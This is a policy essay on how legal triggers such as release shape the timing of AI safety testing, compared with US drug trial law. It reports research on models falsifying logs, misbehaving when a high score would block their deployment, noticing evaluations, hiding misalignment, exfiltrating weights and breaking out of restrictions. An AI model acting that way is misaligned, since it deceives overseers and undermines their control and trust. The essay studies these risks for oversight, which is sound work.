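# How legal trigger points such as market placement shape when AI developers run safety evaluations

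## What a legal trigger is, and where one can fall in the life of an AI model

A legal trigger is an event that brings a legal duty into force. Safety law relies heavily on such triggers. A drug company must satisfy a regulator before the first human dose of a new compound, and an aircraft maker must do so before the first flight of a new design. In the European Union, several duties of companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) begin when they place a model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU. A law that requires safety tests before sale raises the questions of when developers run those tests and what happens with models that are never sold.

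Where a legal trigger falls matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, because developers often use them internally before anyone outside the company can.

### Event, deadline and forbidden activity

Arguments about AI law often fail to distinguish between the event that starts a duty, the deadline for meeting it, and the activity a company may not carry out until it has met that duty. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes rules that show the difference. Under California's SB 53, a critical safety incident starts a duty to report it within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes the same duty after the same kind of event but allows 72 hours. Neither reporting rule makes the developer stop using the model in the meantime. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced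 in the US Senate in 2025, would bar a developer from giving anyone outside the company access to an advanced system unless it had complied with a federal evaluation programme.

A rule of the form "test before you sell" makes the sale the event that triggers the duty to test, the deadline for testing, and the act that is prohibited until the tests are done. The rule sets only the latest date for testing, so a company complies whether it tests a year ahead or finishes the evening before. A company that never sells doesn't have to test under this rule.

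### What tests can show at each stage

The example model is an invented one, used here to illustrate the timing. Its developer finishes pretraining in January. The developer's staff start using the model in March, chosen partners in May and the public in July.

Developers run two kinds of test on such a model. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, especially what harm it could help someone cause. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes structured tests in a particular domain, followed by analysis of the results. It warns that these assessments vary widely in cost and in the strength of the evidence they provide. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model tends to act as its developers intend, for example whether it deceives people or exceeds its instructions.

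In pretraining, the developer trains a network to predict enormous quantities of text. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists forecasts that a company can disclose before this starts: the dates of the run, the computing power it will use and the level of capability it will produce. Once the run begins, the developer can test checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. But at this stage the model continues text rather than reliably following instructions, so a capability test can understate what it will do later.

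Developers can also test such a "base model" for alignment, but the results are an uncertain guide to the finished product. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers mixed synthetic text about aligned or misaligned AI into training at different points. Text added late changed the base models' misalignment rates most. After further training, this pattern became less clear. The models that had received the text about aligned AI throughout pretraining did best, with 13.2% misalignment, against 15.2% for models that received it only in the last 1%.

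That further training is called post-training. It turns the base model into an assistant, partly through examples of good answers and partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Alignment results can change a great deal from one checkpoint to the next during post-training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya followed the company's o3 model through part of its reinforcement learning. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model's output mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of training included no alignment exercises.

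They also compared a late checkpoint from that stretch with the released model. In a scenario that pushed the model to falsify a log, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% of samples at the checkpoint to 0.7% in the released model. In another, where the model found out that a high score would block its own deployment, they rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. A regulator with only the earlier results would have greatly overestimated the released model's misbehaviour in the first scenario and underestimated it in the second. The improvement is also hard to interpret, because the researchers cannot yet tell whether the model learned to act well for the intended reasons or learned to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight.

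Capability and alignment need not change at the same time, either. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, and saved a checkpoint every five steps of a 40-step run. At some point, typically between steps 8 and 24, the models had nearly mastered the task but had not yet begun to misbehave more widely. In five of the seven cases where wider misbehaviour eventually appeared, stopping early would have avoided it entirely while keeping at least 90% of task performance. An alignment test halfway through could therefore have missed serious misbehaviour that appeared by the end of the run, even though a capability test at the same point would have been roughly accurate about the final model.

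Extra training can also hide a fault. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Standard tests then found almost no misaligned answers. When the researchers put coding instructions before the questions, the rate was ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

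Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) takes this worry furthest. Apollo, which tests models for deception, is concerned about a model that secretly pursues its own goals. Tests of the final checkpoint would miss such a model only if it chose well when to act on those goals and its reasoning was too obscure for humans to follow. An earlier checkpoint might have shown the problem openly. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this and that nobody has yet seen such a model emerge in the wild. It also plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has a stake in the answer.

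In March the example model enters internal use, meaning staff rely on it for real work rather than just testing it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal versions often have fewer safeguards and wider permissions, such as write access to experimental code or the ability to launch training runs. Test results from a more restricted version may therefore not apply to the internal one.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview just before this stage in early 2026. Its system card, the safety report that a developer publishes about a model, describes a 24-hour hold before staff could use the model in tools that let it act on a computer. A team ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests, and security specialists probed whether the model would try to smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The team found no coherent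 misaligned goals, and internal use began on 24 February.

The most concerning behaviour was discovered only later, during monitored use. Anthropic explains that its automated tests struggled to imitate very long work sessions, rare behaviour takes a great many transcripts to find, and a one-day window encouraged testers to look for obvious failures. It still considers the check worthwhile and intends to repeat it. It says it introduced the check because it had seen a jump in capability during training.

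Release begins when people outside the company get access. The example model has a limited release to partners in May and a public release in July, and both can use the same weights. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 covers two configurations of one underlying model. Mythos 5 is for vetted partners, while Fable 5 is for the public and has added safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A capability evaluation can therefore give different results for the two configurations, and both can be correct. By this point developers can test the version they intend to ship, but a clean result still has limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

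The model may also change after July. OpenAI says in its 2026 card for GPT-5.6 that it keeps changing its models, and that scores from recent snapshots of launched models may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that passing a test guarantees little after this sort of change. They count a model as aligned if it never gives a forbidden answer to any question on a specified list, and then ask what one more training step can do.

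In the proof, part of the network multiplies its input by two matrices, W₂W₁. Inserting an invertible matrix A and its inverse gives (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁). The insertions cancel, so every output stays the same and no amount of questioning can tell the two models apart. But training adjusts the two matrices separately, and A changes those adjustments. With the right A, a single update on harmless data makes the model give a forbidden answer. The team also built language models that passed standard alignment tests and failed them after one such update. Because the team trained those models to fail, the result shows that hidden fragility can exist, but not how often ordinary updates cause such failures.

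### Where the possible triggers fall

A legislature could attach a duty to test at almost any point in this sequence. The table lists the main options and the date of each for the example model.

| Legal trigger | When it falls for the example model |
|---|---|
| Training compute passes a threshold | During pretraining, so by January if the threshold is low enough |
| First use | March if the company's own staff count, May if only outsiders do |
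| Internal use above some level | March or later, depending on the level |
| Release | May for a limited release, July for a public one |
| A measured capability | The day a test finds it, at any checkpoint |
| The calendar, for example every quarter | End of March, end of June and so on, whatever stage the model has reached |

A trigger based on training compute, the total number of calculations used in training, can fall earliest. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known thresholds: 10²⁵ operations, at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and 10²⁶, at which a former US executive order required reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) considers compute useful because a developer can estimate it before building the model and outsiders who run or monitor the computing facilities may be able to verify it. The report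 also warns against using compute alone, because it predicts risk poorly and better algorithms keep making old thresholds obsolete.

Training compute has also become a weaker proxy for capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) attributes this to the growing importance of reinforcement learning and of the computing power a model uses while answering. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing compute-threshold regime imposes duties based on the computing power used in answering, and a developer can also stay under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

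A trigger based on measured capability is tied more closely to the danger itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks to decide when a model needs stronger controls. But such a trigger works only after somebody tests the model. If nobody tests the example model until June, a dangerous ability it has had since February triggers no duty for four months. The Frontier Model Forum discusses partial remedies, including leading indicators of emerging capabilities and ways to identify training runs that warrant fuller evaluation.

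It is hard to say when internal use begins. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both call for a review of risk assessments when a large developer decides to use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Kwon and Casper observe that a model can move gradually from experiment to daily reliance, with no single moment that counts as deployment. Both statutes also require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. This calendar trigger avoids the problem of dating deployment, but a model that changes daily can change a lot between summaries.

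Suppose the company keeps the example model for itself, so that nothing happens in May or July. A release trigger never fires, but the compute, internal-use and calendar triggers still can, as can a capability trigger if somebody tests the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model intended solely for internal use may likewise escape third-party evaluation when a planned public launch is what triggers it.

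### METR's case for testing before release

The gap matters only if a model can do harm before release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by the independent evaluation organisation METR, argues that it can. METR disputes an assumption that AI policy took from product safety, that a product's main risk is to its user. On that assumption, it makes sense to crash-test a car or check a toy for choking hazards before sale, because few people face the danger earlier. METR accepts this reasoning for ordinary products, and for AI if most of the risk comes from malicious customers or mass adoption.

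Its objection is that merely possessing a powerful model, or using it inside the company, can endanger people who aren't customers. Thieves may steal the weights. That risk exists for the example model by January and lasts as long as the company keeps the weights, even if it stops using the model. Employees may misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons, which becomes a serious possibility in March. The model itself may also pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers, and METR thinks this could happen even during training. A test in June comes before the July release but after all of these risks have begun.

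METR considers testing before release probably necessary but insufficient. It asks developers to forecast capabilities before training and to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at a minimum before widespread internal use. For the example model, that means before March. It also calls for stronger security, internal monitoring and more disclosure about models that are not yet public.

When METR wrote this, the loss-of-control part was largely a prediction. Developers have since recorded models breaking out of restrictions during internal testing and use, which makes it considerably harder to treat an unreleased model as harmless. The argument from theft supports a somewhat different duty. A company can use an early capability evaluation to learn how dangerous a stolen copy would be, and so how much protection the weights need, but the evaluation doesn't prevent theft. A law aimed at theft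 would have to require security measures by the time the weights exist, whatever date it set for the tests.

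## Why a duty tied to release draws testing towards release

When the law requires tests only by release, whether a developer runs them earlier depends on what an early test would save and what it would cost.

### The developer's calculation

Suppose the law requires the developer of the example model to test it before release, and the developer plans to do so in June. It is now deciding whether to run the same tests in February as well, before staff start using the model. Let p be the chance that the February tests find a fault that would otherwise turn up in June. Fixing the fault costs E if the developer finds it early and L if it finds it late, when it has to redo more work. Let r be the cost of testing again because the model has since changed. Testing early pays if

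p × (L − E) > r

Suppose, with invented figures, that p is 0.1, L is $30 million and E is $10 million. The February tests then save the developer $2 million on average. A second round of testing (r) costs $3 million, so the developer waits. It would test early if the chance of finding a fault (p) rose above 15%, or if r fell below $2 million.

However, the developer has not counted the harm that the fault could cause to people outside the company between March and June. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines one way this could begin, in which a company automates its AI research with a model that is secretly scheming against it. Suppose the February tests would remove a 0.001 chance of $5 billion in harm to outsiders. That is worth another $5 million on average, which brings the total benefit to $7 million against a cost of $3 million. The early test would therefore be worthwhile for society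 as a whole. It would still be worthwhile if the tests caught only half of the faults, since the benefit would then be $3.5 million.

Nobody has a good estimate of the value set at 0.001, and a value below 0.0002 would reverse the answer. The calculation shows how a company's interest can diverge from the public's, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

Estimating p also requires care, because an early test saves money only if the fault would otherwise have lasted until release. OpenAI saw its o3 checkpoint falsify logs, but this behaviour had almost vanished by release, so a special effort to fix the checkpoint might have achieved very little. If alignment results generally change more than capability results during post-training, a release trigger will probably delay alignment evaluations more than capability evaluations.

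### How much of the delay comes from the law

Part of r does not depend on the law. A careful company would retest a model that had changed a great deal since February even if no law required it. But suppose the example model hardly changes after February, so that the early results still hold. With no law, a developer that wanted to test once would do it in February, when repairs are cheaper. A duty to test the released version makes the June round compulsory. The February round would then cost an extra $3 million and save only $2 million, so the developer drops it, and the law has moved the test from February to June.

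A duty tied to release can also lead to earlier testing. A company that would otherwise never have tested has to build the tests for June, and once it has them, an extra run in February may cost less than $2 million.

When developers test therefore depends heavily on whether early results count as legal evidence. Kwon and Casper explain that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a transparency report before a developer gives third parties access to a new frontier model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI ties its detailed model reports to placing on the market. A developer can use early results in preparing such documents, but it still has to describe the version it ships. The EU code somewhat weakens the incentive to test close to release by also calling for risk assessment throughout a model's life. *Certified Safe* (2024) sketches a scheme that would go further, with one approval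 before development and another before deployment.

An announced launch date makes a fault found late more expensive, because retraining takes time and a missed launch loses sales. This raises L, which by the formula is a reason to test *earlier*. Money already spent shouldn't affect a rational company's decision, because it can't recover that money either way. Suppose a developer has promised customers a model in July but has waited until June to test it. It must now decide how thoroughly to test. A fault it finds costs it $30 million, while the cost of one it misses may fall mostly on other people. That gives it a reason to choose tests the model will probably pass, or to suppress a fault's symptom without fixing the cause. A legal duty that sets a date for testing but no standard does little to prevent this.

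Finally, under a pure release trigger, a developer has no duty to test a model that it never releases. Suppose that in February the developer sees only a 50% chance of release. Because it would pay for the late repair only if it released the model, the expected cost of waiting falls from $30 million to $15 million per fault, and the early test saves 0.1 × ($15 million − $10 million) = $0.5 million. The expected harm to outsiders from internal use is still $5 million, so uncertainty about release reduces the company's incentive to test early without making the model any safer.

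The EU, California and New York rules all cover some internal use, so their duties are not tied purely to release. Kwon and Casper still warn that the most capable systems may stay inside companies, where oversight is weakest. A testing bill of a few million dollars seems unlikely by itself to keep a profitable model off the market. It is more likely to matter for a model that the company already had reasons to keep in-house, such as one that speeds up its own research.

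### What pulls testing earlier

Lost revenue could easily outweigh all this. If finding a fault late would delay the launch by a month, at an extra cost of $15 million, L − E rises to $35 million. The early test now saves $3.5 million, so the developer runs it even without a legal duty to do so. A month's delay could cost a company with a large business far more.

The company also needs the model to work, because staff who rely on it from March will lose time if it misreports what it has done or damages their files. This gives the company a good reason to look for faults that hurt its own business, but less reason to look for a skill, such as knowledge of pathogens, that causes staff no trouble and becomes dangerous if somebody steals the weights.

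A fault damages a company's reputation only if people find out about it. Kwon and Casper note that external release produces user reports, press coverage and independent research, while internal use produces no such signals. An embarrassing fault in a public product can therefore harm a company much more than the same fault in a system used only internally, unless an employee reports the internal fault or the damage spreads outside the company.

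Liability, the duty to pay for harm after it happens, could in principle make the company count the missing $5 million. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, worked out when it would. In his model a company spends x on care, which lowers the probability π(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society wants the company to minimise

x + π(x) × h

but under liability the company minimises

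x + π(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the chance that anyone sues and y is the company's assets. It takes too little care if victims might not sue, or if the harm exceeds what it can pay.

In the example, the developer will test early only if it faces more than $1 million in additional expected cost. With a 0.001 chance of harm, q × min($5 billion, y) must therefore exceed $1 billion. A company with $10 billion in assets will test in February if it thinks the chance of a lawsuit is above 20%. A start-up with $500 million in assets won't, even if a lawsuit is certain, because it expects to pay at most $0.5 million.

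In Shavell's model, safety regulation fails differently, because the regulator knows the range of risks across companies but not which company poses which risk. It therefore sets a single standard to suit the average, and safe companies spend too much on care while dangerous ones spend too little. Combining regulation with liability is generally better, because the regulator can set a lower minimum and rely on liability to push the riskier companies above it. If liability is too weak to do that for any company, adding it to regulation achieves nothing.

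*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four factors that should decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability. The second and third factors favour regulation, because the damage from a serious accident could exceed a company's assets, and victims might never trace the harm to a model they didn't know existed.

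Shavell's reasoning fits AI fairly well on those points, but his basic model fits badly in assuming that each company knows its own risk. Developers run safety tests largely because they don't know theirs. The model also treats care as a single amount and leaves out timing, so it can show that a company will take too little care but not that it will take care too late.

### When a company tests in order to persuade

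*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models testing over time. A company pays for tests, one after another, to persuade an evaluator such as a drug regulator to approve a product. The company gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad, while the evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. At every moment the company can continue testing, apply for approval or give up.

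In the simplest version, the company may apply only once. Suppose the evaluator gains 1 from approving a good product and loses 9 from approving a bad one. The evaluator breaks even at 90% confidence that the product is good, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. The company stops testing once its evidence reaches that level, because it wanted the evidence only to persuade the evaluator. For the same reason, a February test that the evaluator would ignore has no value to the company.

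When an evaluator can keep asking for more evidence, a stricter standard makes approval harder to win, so companies give up on testing doubtful products sooner. Henry and Ottaviani find that an evaluator does better by committing in advance to a somewhat more lenient standard, which keeps companies testing for longer when early results are poor. This commitment is also best for society if tests and delay cost nothing, but if they cost enough, society does better when the company only has to clear the evaluator's break-even point.

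Several of the theory's assumptions fit drugs much better than AI. It assumes that a product is good or bad from the start, so old evidence keeps its value, but an AI model changes during testing. It assumes that test results are public, whereas AI developers choose much of what they publish. It treats approval as irreversible, which is true for weights that anyone can download but not for a model that the company runs on its own servers. The basic version also leaves out liability and damage to reputation. The biggest mismatch is the assumption that no harm can occur before approval, which excludes any harm from months of internal use.

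Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, add a stage after market entry in which the company or regulator keeps learning and can withdraw a product that looks bad. With no regulation, the company in their model starts selling at once and never withdraws. They favour lifting liability if a good product would bring large benefits to people other than its maker, and otherwise using liability to discourage excessive experimentation. The added stage brings the model closer to how developers update and monitor AI models, but learning from use still begins only at market entry.

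### The case for testing the final version

A late test has the advantage of examining the version the public will use. That version usually comes with refusal training, content filters and limits on use, most of which may not exist in February. If the main danger is that a customer will use the model to build a weapon, the developer needs to know whether the finished safeguards stop that customer. A February test can show how dangerous the underlying model is, but not whether those safeguards work.

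Some facts also emerge only with use. Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview, for example, revealed what its one-day check had missed. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) analyses activities whose harm becomes clearer only once they are under way, when undoing them is costly. Such late discoveries are a reason to test again later, and to watch internal use closely from the first day, while the company can still stop it easily.

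Testers may also have better tools by June. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models different ways of pacing AI development and finds that late delay helps when safety research becomes more productive as AI becomes more capable. But rules that moved computing power into safety research early lowered risk most consistently across the ten versions of the technology it tested. The simulation concerns research budgets, so it applies to test dates only by analogy.

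These arguments make a good case for the June test. They justify skipping the February test only if the developer lacks the resources for both or if nearly all the risk falls on users. The June test also reveals little about the model staff have used since March if it is a "helpful-only" version, which developers design to comply with any request.

### Predictions

If a release trigger determines when developers test, required tests planned for June should move later when a launch is postponed from July to September. Outside evaluators' testing windows should also usually end just before release. If the tests stay in June, the developer's own engineering schedule matters more than the trigger. Researchers can make a similar check with drug review deadlines by seeing whether work bunches up before a legal date.

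Most companies would probably test just before a launch even without a legal duty, so a cluster of tests at that point is weak evidence by itself that the duty affects timing. A change in the law would provide better evidence. If the duty affects timing, developers covered by the new rule should change when they test, while other developers should not.

If developers weigh cost when they schedule tests, they are likely to run cheap automated tests early and often, and to leave expensive work by outside experts until late. They are also likely to test a model they keep for themselves less than an equally capable one they sell, except where the law also covers internal use. If liability matters, companies with more assets are likely to test earlier than small ones.

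Anthropic's 24-hour hold before internal use fits this pattern, since it was early, voluntary and caused little delay. The strongest evidence against the theory would be a developer that regularly keeps new models from its own staff for weeks of alignment testing when no law requires it.

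## Drug law: tests before the first human dose, before sale and after sale

In the United States, a drug company may not give a new compound to any person, even a volunteer on its own staff, until it has tested the compound in the laboratory, sent the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and given the agency up to 30 days to object. The company needs separate approval to sell the drug and must keep reporting on the drug's safety afterwards. The United States introduced these legal triggers one at a time.

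### How the triggers accumulated

Before 1938, a US company could sell most medicines without first showing that they were safe. In 1937 one firm sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing the mixture for toxicity, and more than 100 people died. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made companies submit evidence of safety before sale. If the FDA did not object within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could start selling.

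This release trigger left a large gap because a company could still send an unapproved drug to doctors for "investigational use" with little oversight. The American licensee of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, gave it to more than 1,000 doctors while the FDA was considering the application to sell it. The FDA never approved that application, but thousands of Americans took the drug.

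Congress closed much of the gap in 1962. The new law let the FDA demand "substantial evidence" that a drug was safe and effective, which the agency took to mean two trials, according to *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, an article in the health news outlet STAT. The law also gave the FDA control over experiments on people, so it could require laboratory tests before the first human dose. Companies could no longer start selling a drug just because the FDA had run out of time to review it.

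The main gates today are as follows.

| Gate | Evidence due | Who judges it | Forbidden until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human dose | Toxicity studies, manufacturing details and a trial plan | The FDA, which has 30 days to object, and an ethics board | Giving the drug to any person |
| Each later trial | A new trial plan, with further safety data where relevant | An ethics board; the FDA receives the plan and can stop the trial | Starting that trial |
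| Sale | Substantial evidence of effectiveness, and enough safety data to weigh benefits against risks | The FDA | Selling or promoting the drug |
| Major change after approval | Data on the effects of the change | The FDA | Distributing the changed drug |

### Before the first human dose

Part 312 of the federal drug regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, governs human trials. It exempts compounds intended only for test tubes and laboratory animals, provided the company follows the shipping rules. The company must file an investigational new drug application, or IND, only when it wants to give the drug to a person.

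The IND includes the results of toxicity studies in animals or in the laboratory. For each study covered by the "good laboratory practice" rules on running and documenting safety studies, the company must state that it followed the rules or explain why it did not. It must also identify the people who concluded that a human trial would be reasonably safe. A short trial in a few volunteers requires less testing than a long one, so the company can postpone some animal studies until more people are about to take the drug for longer.

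The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or sooner if the agency agrees, according to the FDA's internal procedures. To delay it further, the agency must order a clinical hold. A trial can therefore start without a response from the FDA, whereas a drug cannot go on sale until the agency approves it. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* acknowledges that the process gives reviewers little time. The difference is easier to defend because a first trial is usually small and closely monitored, while a drug on sale may reach millions of people.

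The requirement applies whether or not the company plans to sell the drug. The regulations count any use of a drug in people as an experiment, except the use of a marketed drug in ordinary medical practice. A firm that wanted to keep a promising stimulant for its own staff would still need an IND.

The FDA is trying to start its review earlier. In September 2026 it opened a pilot programme that pairs companies with research institutions (FDA, 2026). FDA staff review parts of an application as they are ready, so that companies can fix problems before the 30-day review period begins. Wicks (2026) points out in *FDA’s Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* that the programme mostly concerns what happens before that period. If the programme works, companies will have a stronger reason to produce evidence early, because FDA staff will read it early.

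### The three phases

Trials of a new drug usually go through three phases, which can overlap. Phase 1 generally involves 20 to 80 people and examines how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and tests whether the drug works. Phase 3 usually involves several hundred to several thousand patients and provides most of the evidence for weighing benefits against risks.

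Once an IND is in effect, a company can start another trial, including one in a later phase, without a new 30-day wait. It must first send the plan to the FDA and get approval from an institutional review board, the ethics board that protects participants. Raising the dose above the one in the current plan requires the same two steps. In phase 1, the FDA concentrates on the safety of the volunteers. In later phases, it also assesses whether the trials are scientifically sound enough to support an approval.

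During the trials, the company may not promote the drug as safe or effective, sell it commercially or test-market it. It can charge participants only with the FDA's written permission. It also may not "unduly prolong" a trial after it has enough data to apply for approval. Otherwise, a company could keep supplying a drug for years through a trial that no longer produced useful data.

### Permission to sell, and the move to one pivotal trial

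To sell the drug, the company submits a marketing application under part 314 of the regulations. Antibodies, vaccines and other biological products have a parallel procedure. The company must provide substantial evidence of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled" investigations. These use methods such as a comparison group, random assignment and blinding to separate the drug's effect from chance, bias and natural recovery. The FDA must also find that the benefits outweigh the risks.

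For decades the FDA usually expected two pivotal trials, the main trials meant to prove that a drug works. In 1997 Congress let it accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence. In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, and the head of its centre for biological products, Vinay Prasad, announced that this would become the default (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*).

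They concede that the case for two trials has a sound statistical basis. At the usual threshold, a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of a false positive in one trial, and about a 0.06% chance of false positives in two independent trials. But they argue that researchers now understand far more about how drugs act, and so seldom test a substance with no idea whether it will work.

The strength of that reply depends on how likely the drug was to work before the trial. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the drugs entering pivotal trials work, and that a trial passes 90% of working drugs and 2.5% of useless ones. Out of 1,000 drugs given one trial each, 450 that work and 12.5 that don't would pass, so about 3% of the successes would be false. If only one drug in ten works, 90 good drugs and 22.5 useless ones would pass, and 20% of the successes would be false. A second trial would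 cut that to under 1%. The draft guidance that followed in June, FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), warns that one trial at the usual threshold may be inadequate when the prior chance of success is low. It calls for either a highly persuasive trial or strong confirmatory evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a related disease.

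Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former senior officials had already raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy. Comments on the draft closed on 22 September.

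The FDA still requires evidence before sale, but it is reducing the amount and plans to collect more data after sale. The change could help show how much testing the law causes. Prasad and Makary estimate that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million, so if companies stop running second trials once the FDA stops expecting them, the old expectation was probably why they ran them. Comparing trials before and after the change won't fully isolate its effect, because the practice was already changing. BioPharma Dive notes that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 reached the market with only one pivotal trial.

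### Duties after approval

Once a drug is approved, part 314 requires the company to report side effects that are both serious and unexpected within 15 days of learning about them. The company must also send the FDA safety reports every quarter for the first three years and every year after that. Some approvals also require further studies, such as confirmatory trials or tests in children, by a set date.

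The company generally needs permission before it distributes a drug with a major change to its formula or manufacturing process, but it can list minor changes in its next annual report. The FDA can withdraw an approval if later evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or doesn't work.

### TGN1412: a first dose that met the rules

A drug can pass the tests required before the first human dose and still seriously harm the people who take it. On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men at Northwick Park Hospital in London received TGN1412, an antibody designed to stimulate T cells, which are part of the immune system. Within 90 minutes, all six had a severe reaction in which their immune cells released large amounts of signalling molecules called cytokines. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* records that the men had received the drug at about the same time and that all were in intensive care within 16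 hours. They survived, some with permanent injuries.

The drug's developer, TeGenero, had tested it in animals. According to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, mouse studies had suggested that the drug would mainly multiply the T cells that calm an immune response. Monkeys had shown no sign of danger either, because one type of their memory T cells lacks the receptor the drug binds to in humans. TeGenero set the first human dose at about one five-hundredth of a dose that had not harmed monkeys. This seemingly cautious choice relied on monkeys and humans responding similarly.

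A review titled *TGN1412* says that the monkeys had released low levels of cytokines, which should have prompted more caution, and that the developer had done too few tests on human cells. In 2007, *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* described laboratory methods that did reproduce the reaction. When researchers fixed the antibody in place before exposing human white blood cells to it, the cells released large amounts of cytokines. These methods could have revealed the danger without any volunteers, although the researchers devised them after they knew what to look for.

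The British government appointed an expert group under the immunologist Gordon Duff. According to PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*, the group provisionally concluded that the animal and laboratory studies had met the formal requirements but failed to predict a safe human dose. The trigger had come early enough, but the tests it required measured the wrong thing, so an earlier deadline would not have helped.

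The group made 22 recommendations. One of the simplest, described in Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*, was to give the first dose in similar trials to one person and wait before dosing anyone else. That would probably have protected five of the six volunteers, though not the first.

In 2007 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued a guideline on first-in-human trials that adopted this idea. For high-risk drugs, the guideline also recommended working out the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, and starting there if it was lower than the dose the animal studies supported.

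### BIA 10-2474: harm after a safe first dose

Ten years later, a trial in Rennes, France, went wrong at a later step, when it moved from single to repeated doses. The drug, BIA 10-2474, made by the Portuguese company Bial, blocked an enzyme called FAAH that breaks down some of the body's own cannabis-like molecules. Volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 mg without serious trouble. *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* (Mallet, Dubray and Dualé, 2016) reports that six participants on the highest repeated dose suffered serious adverse events in January 2016. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* gives that dose as 50 mg a day. One of the six went to hospital after his fifth dose, fell into a coma and died. The other five took a sixth dose the morning after he went to hospital, before the trial stopped.

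The single-dose tests had missed a danger that appeared only when the drug built up or exposure lasted longer. Accounts differ on how well the animals had tolerated the drug. *Beyond Body Weight* says they tolerated it adequately, while *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* reports deaths when researchers raised doses to find the limit, and unsteadiness and weakness even at doses below the toxic range. But unsteadiness is common in animals given high doses and would not by itself have predicted a fatal brain injury in people.

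After nearly 18 months of investigation, the FDA and the EMA concluded that this compound had acted on targets other than FAAH, according to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*. Hundreds of people had taken other FAAH inhibitors without similar harm.

In 2017 the EMA revised its guideline to cover repeated-dose trials as well as the first dose. Under the new version, companies should set a maximum dose in advance, review the results from one group before moving to the next, and write down rules for when to stop. These changes make each increase in exposure a small checkpoint.

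Both cases are famous because they are unusual. Volunteer studies of drugs other than cancer treatments rarely report serious harm, so the cases show how checks before the first human dose can fail, but not that they often do. In each trial, the harm was confined to six people. Some reactions appear only when a person takes the drug, so testing itself exposes people to risk. Under drug law, trials limit the damage by starting with very few people.

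### Applying the drug model to AI

For the example model, the closest equivalent of a first human dose comes in March, when staff begin to use it for real work. If they start on 1 March, the developer has to file its evidence by 30 January to allow for a 30-day wait. Unlike a release trigger, this requirement applies even if the company never releases the model. A strict version could apply earlier, because people paid to rate the model's answers may already be talking to it during post-training.

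Under the same approach, the limited release in May would have to be a trial rather than a commercial launch, and the public release in July would need approval. A developer that wanted paying partners in May would have to get approval before then.

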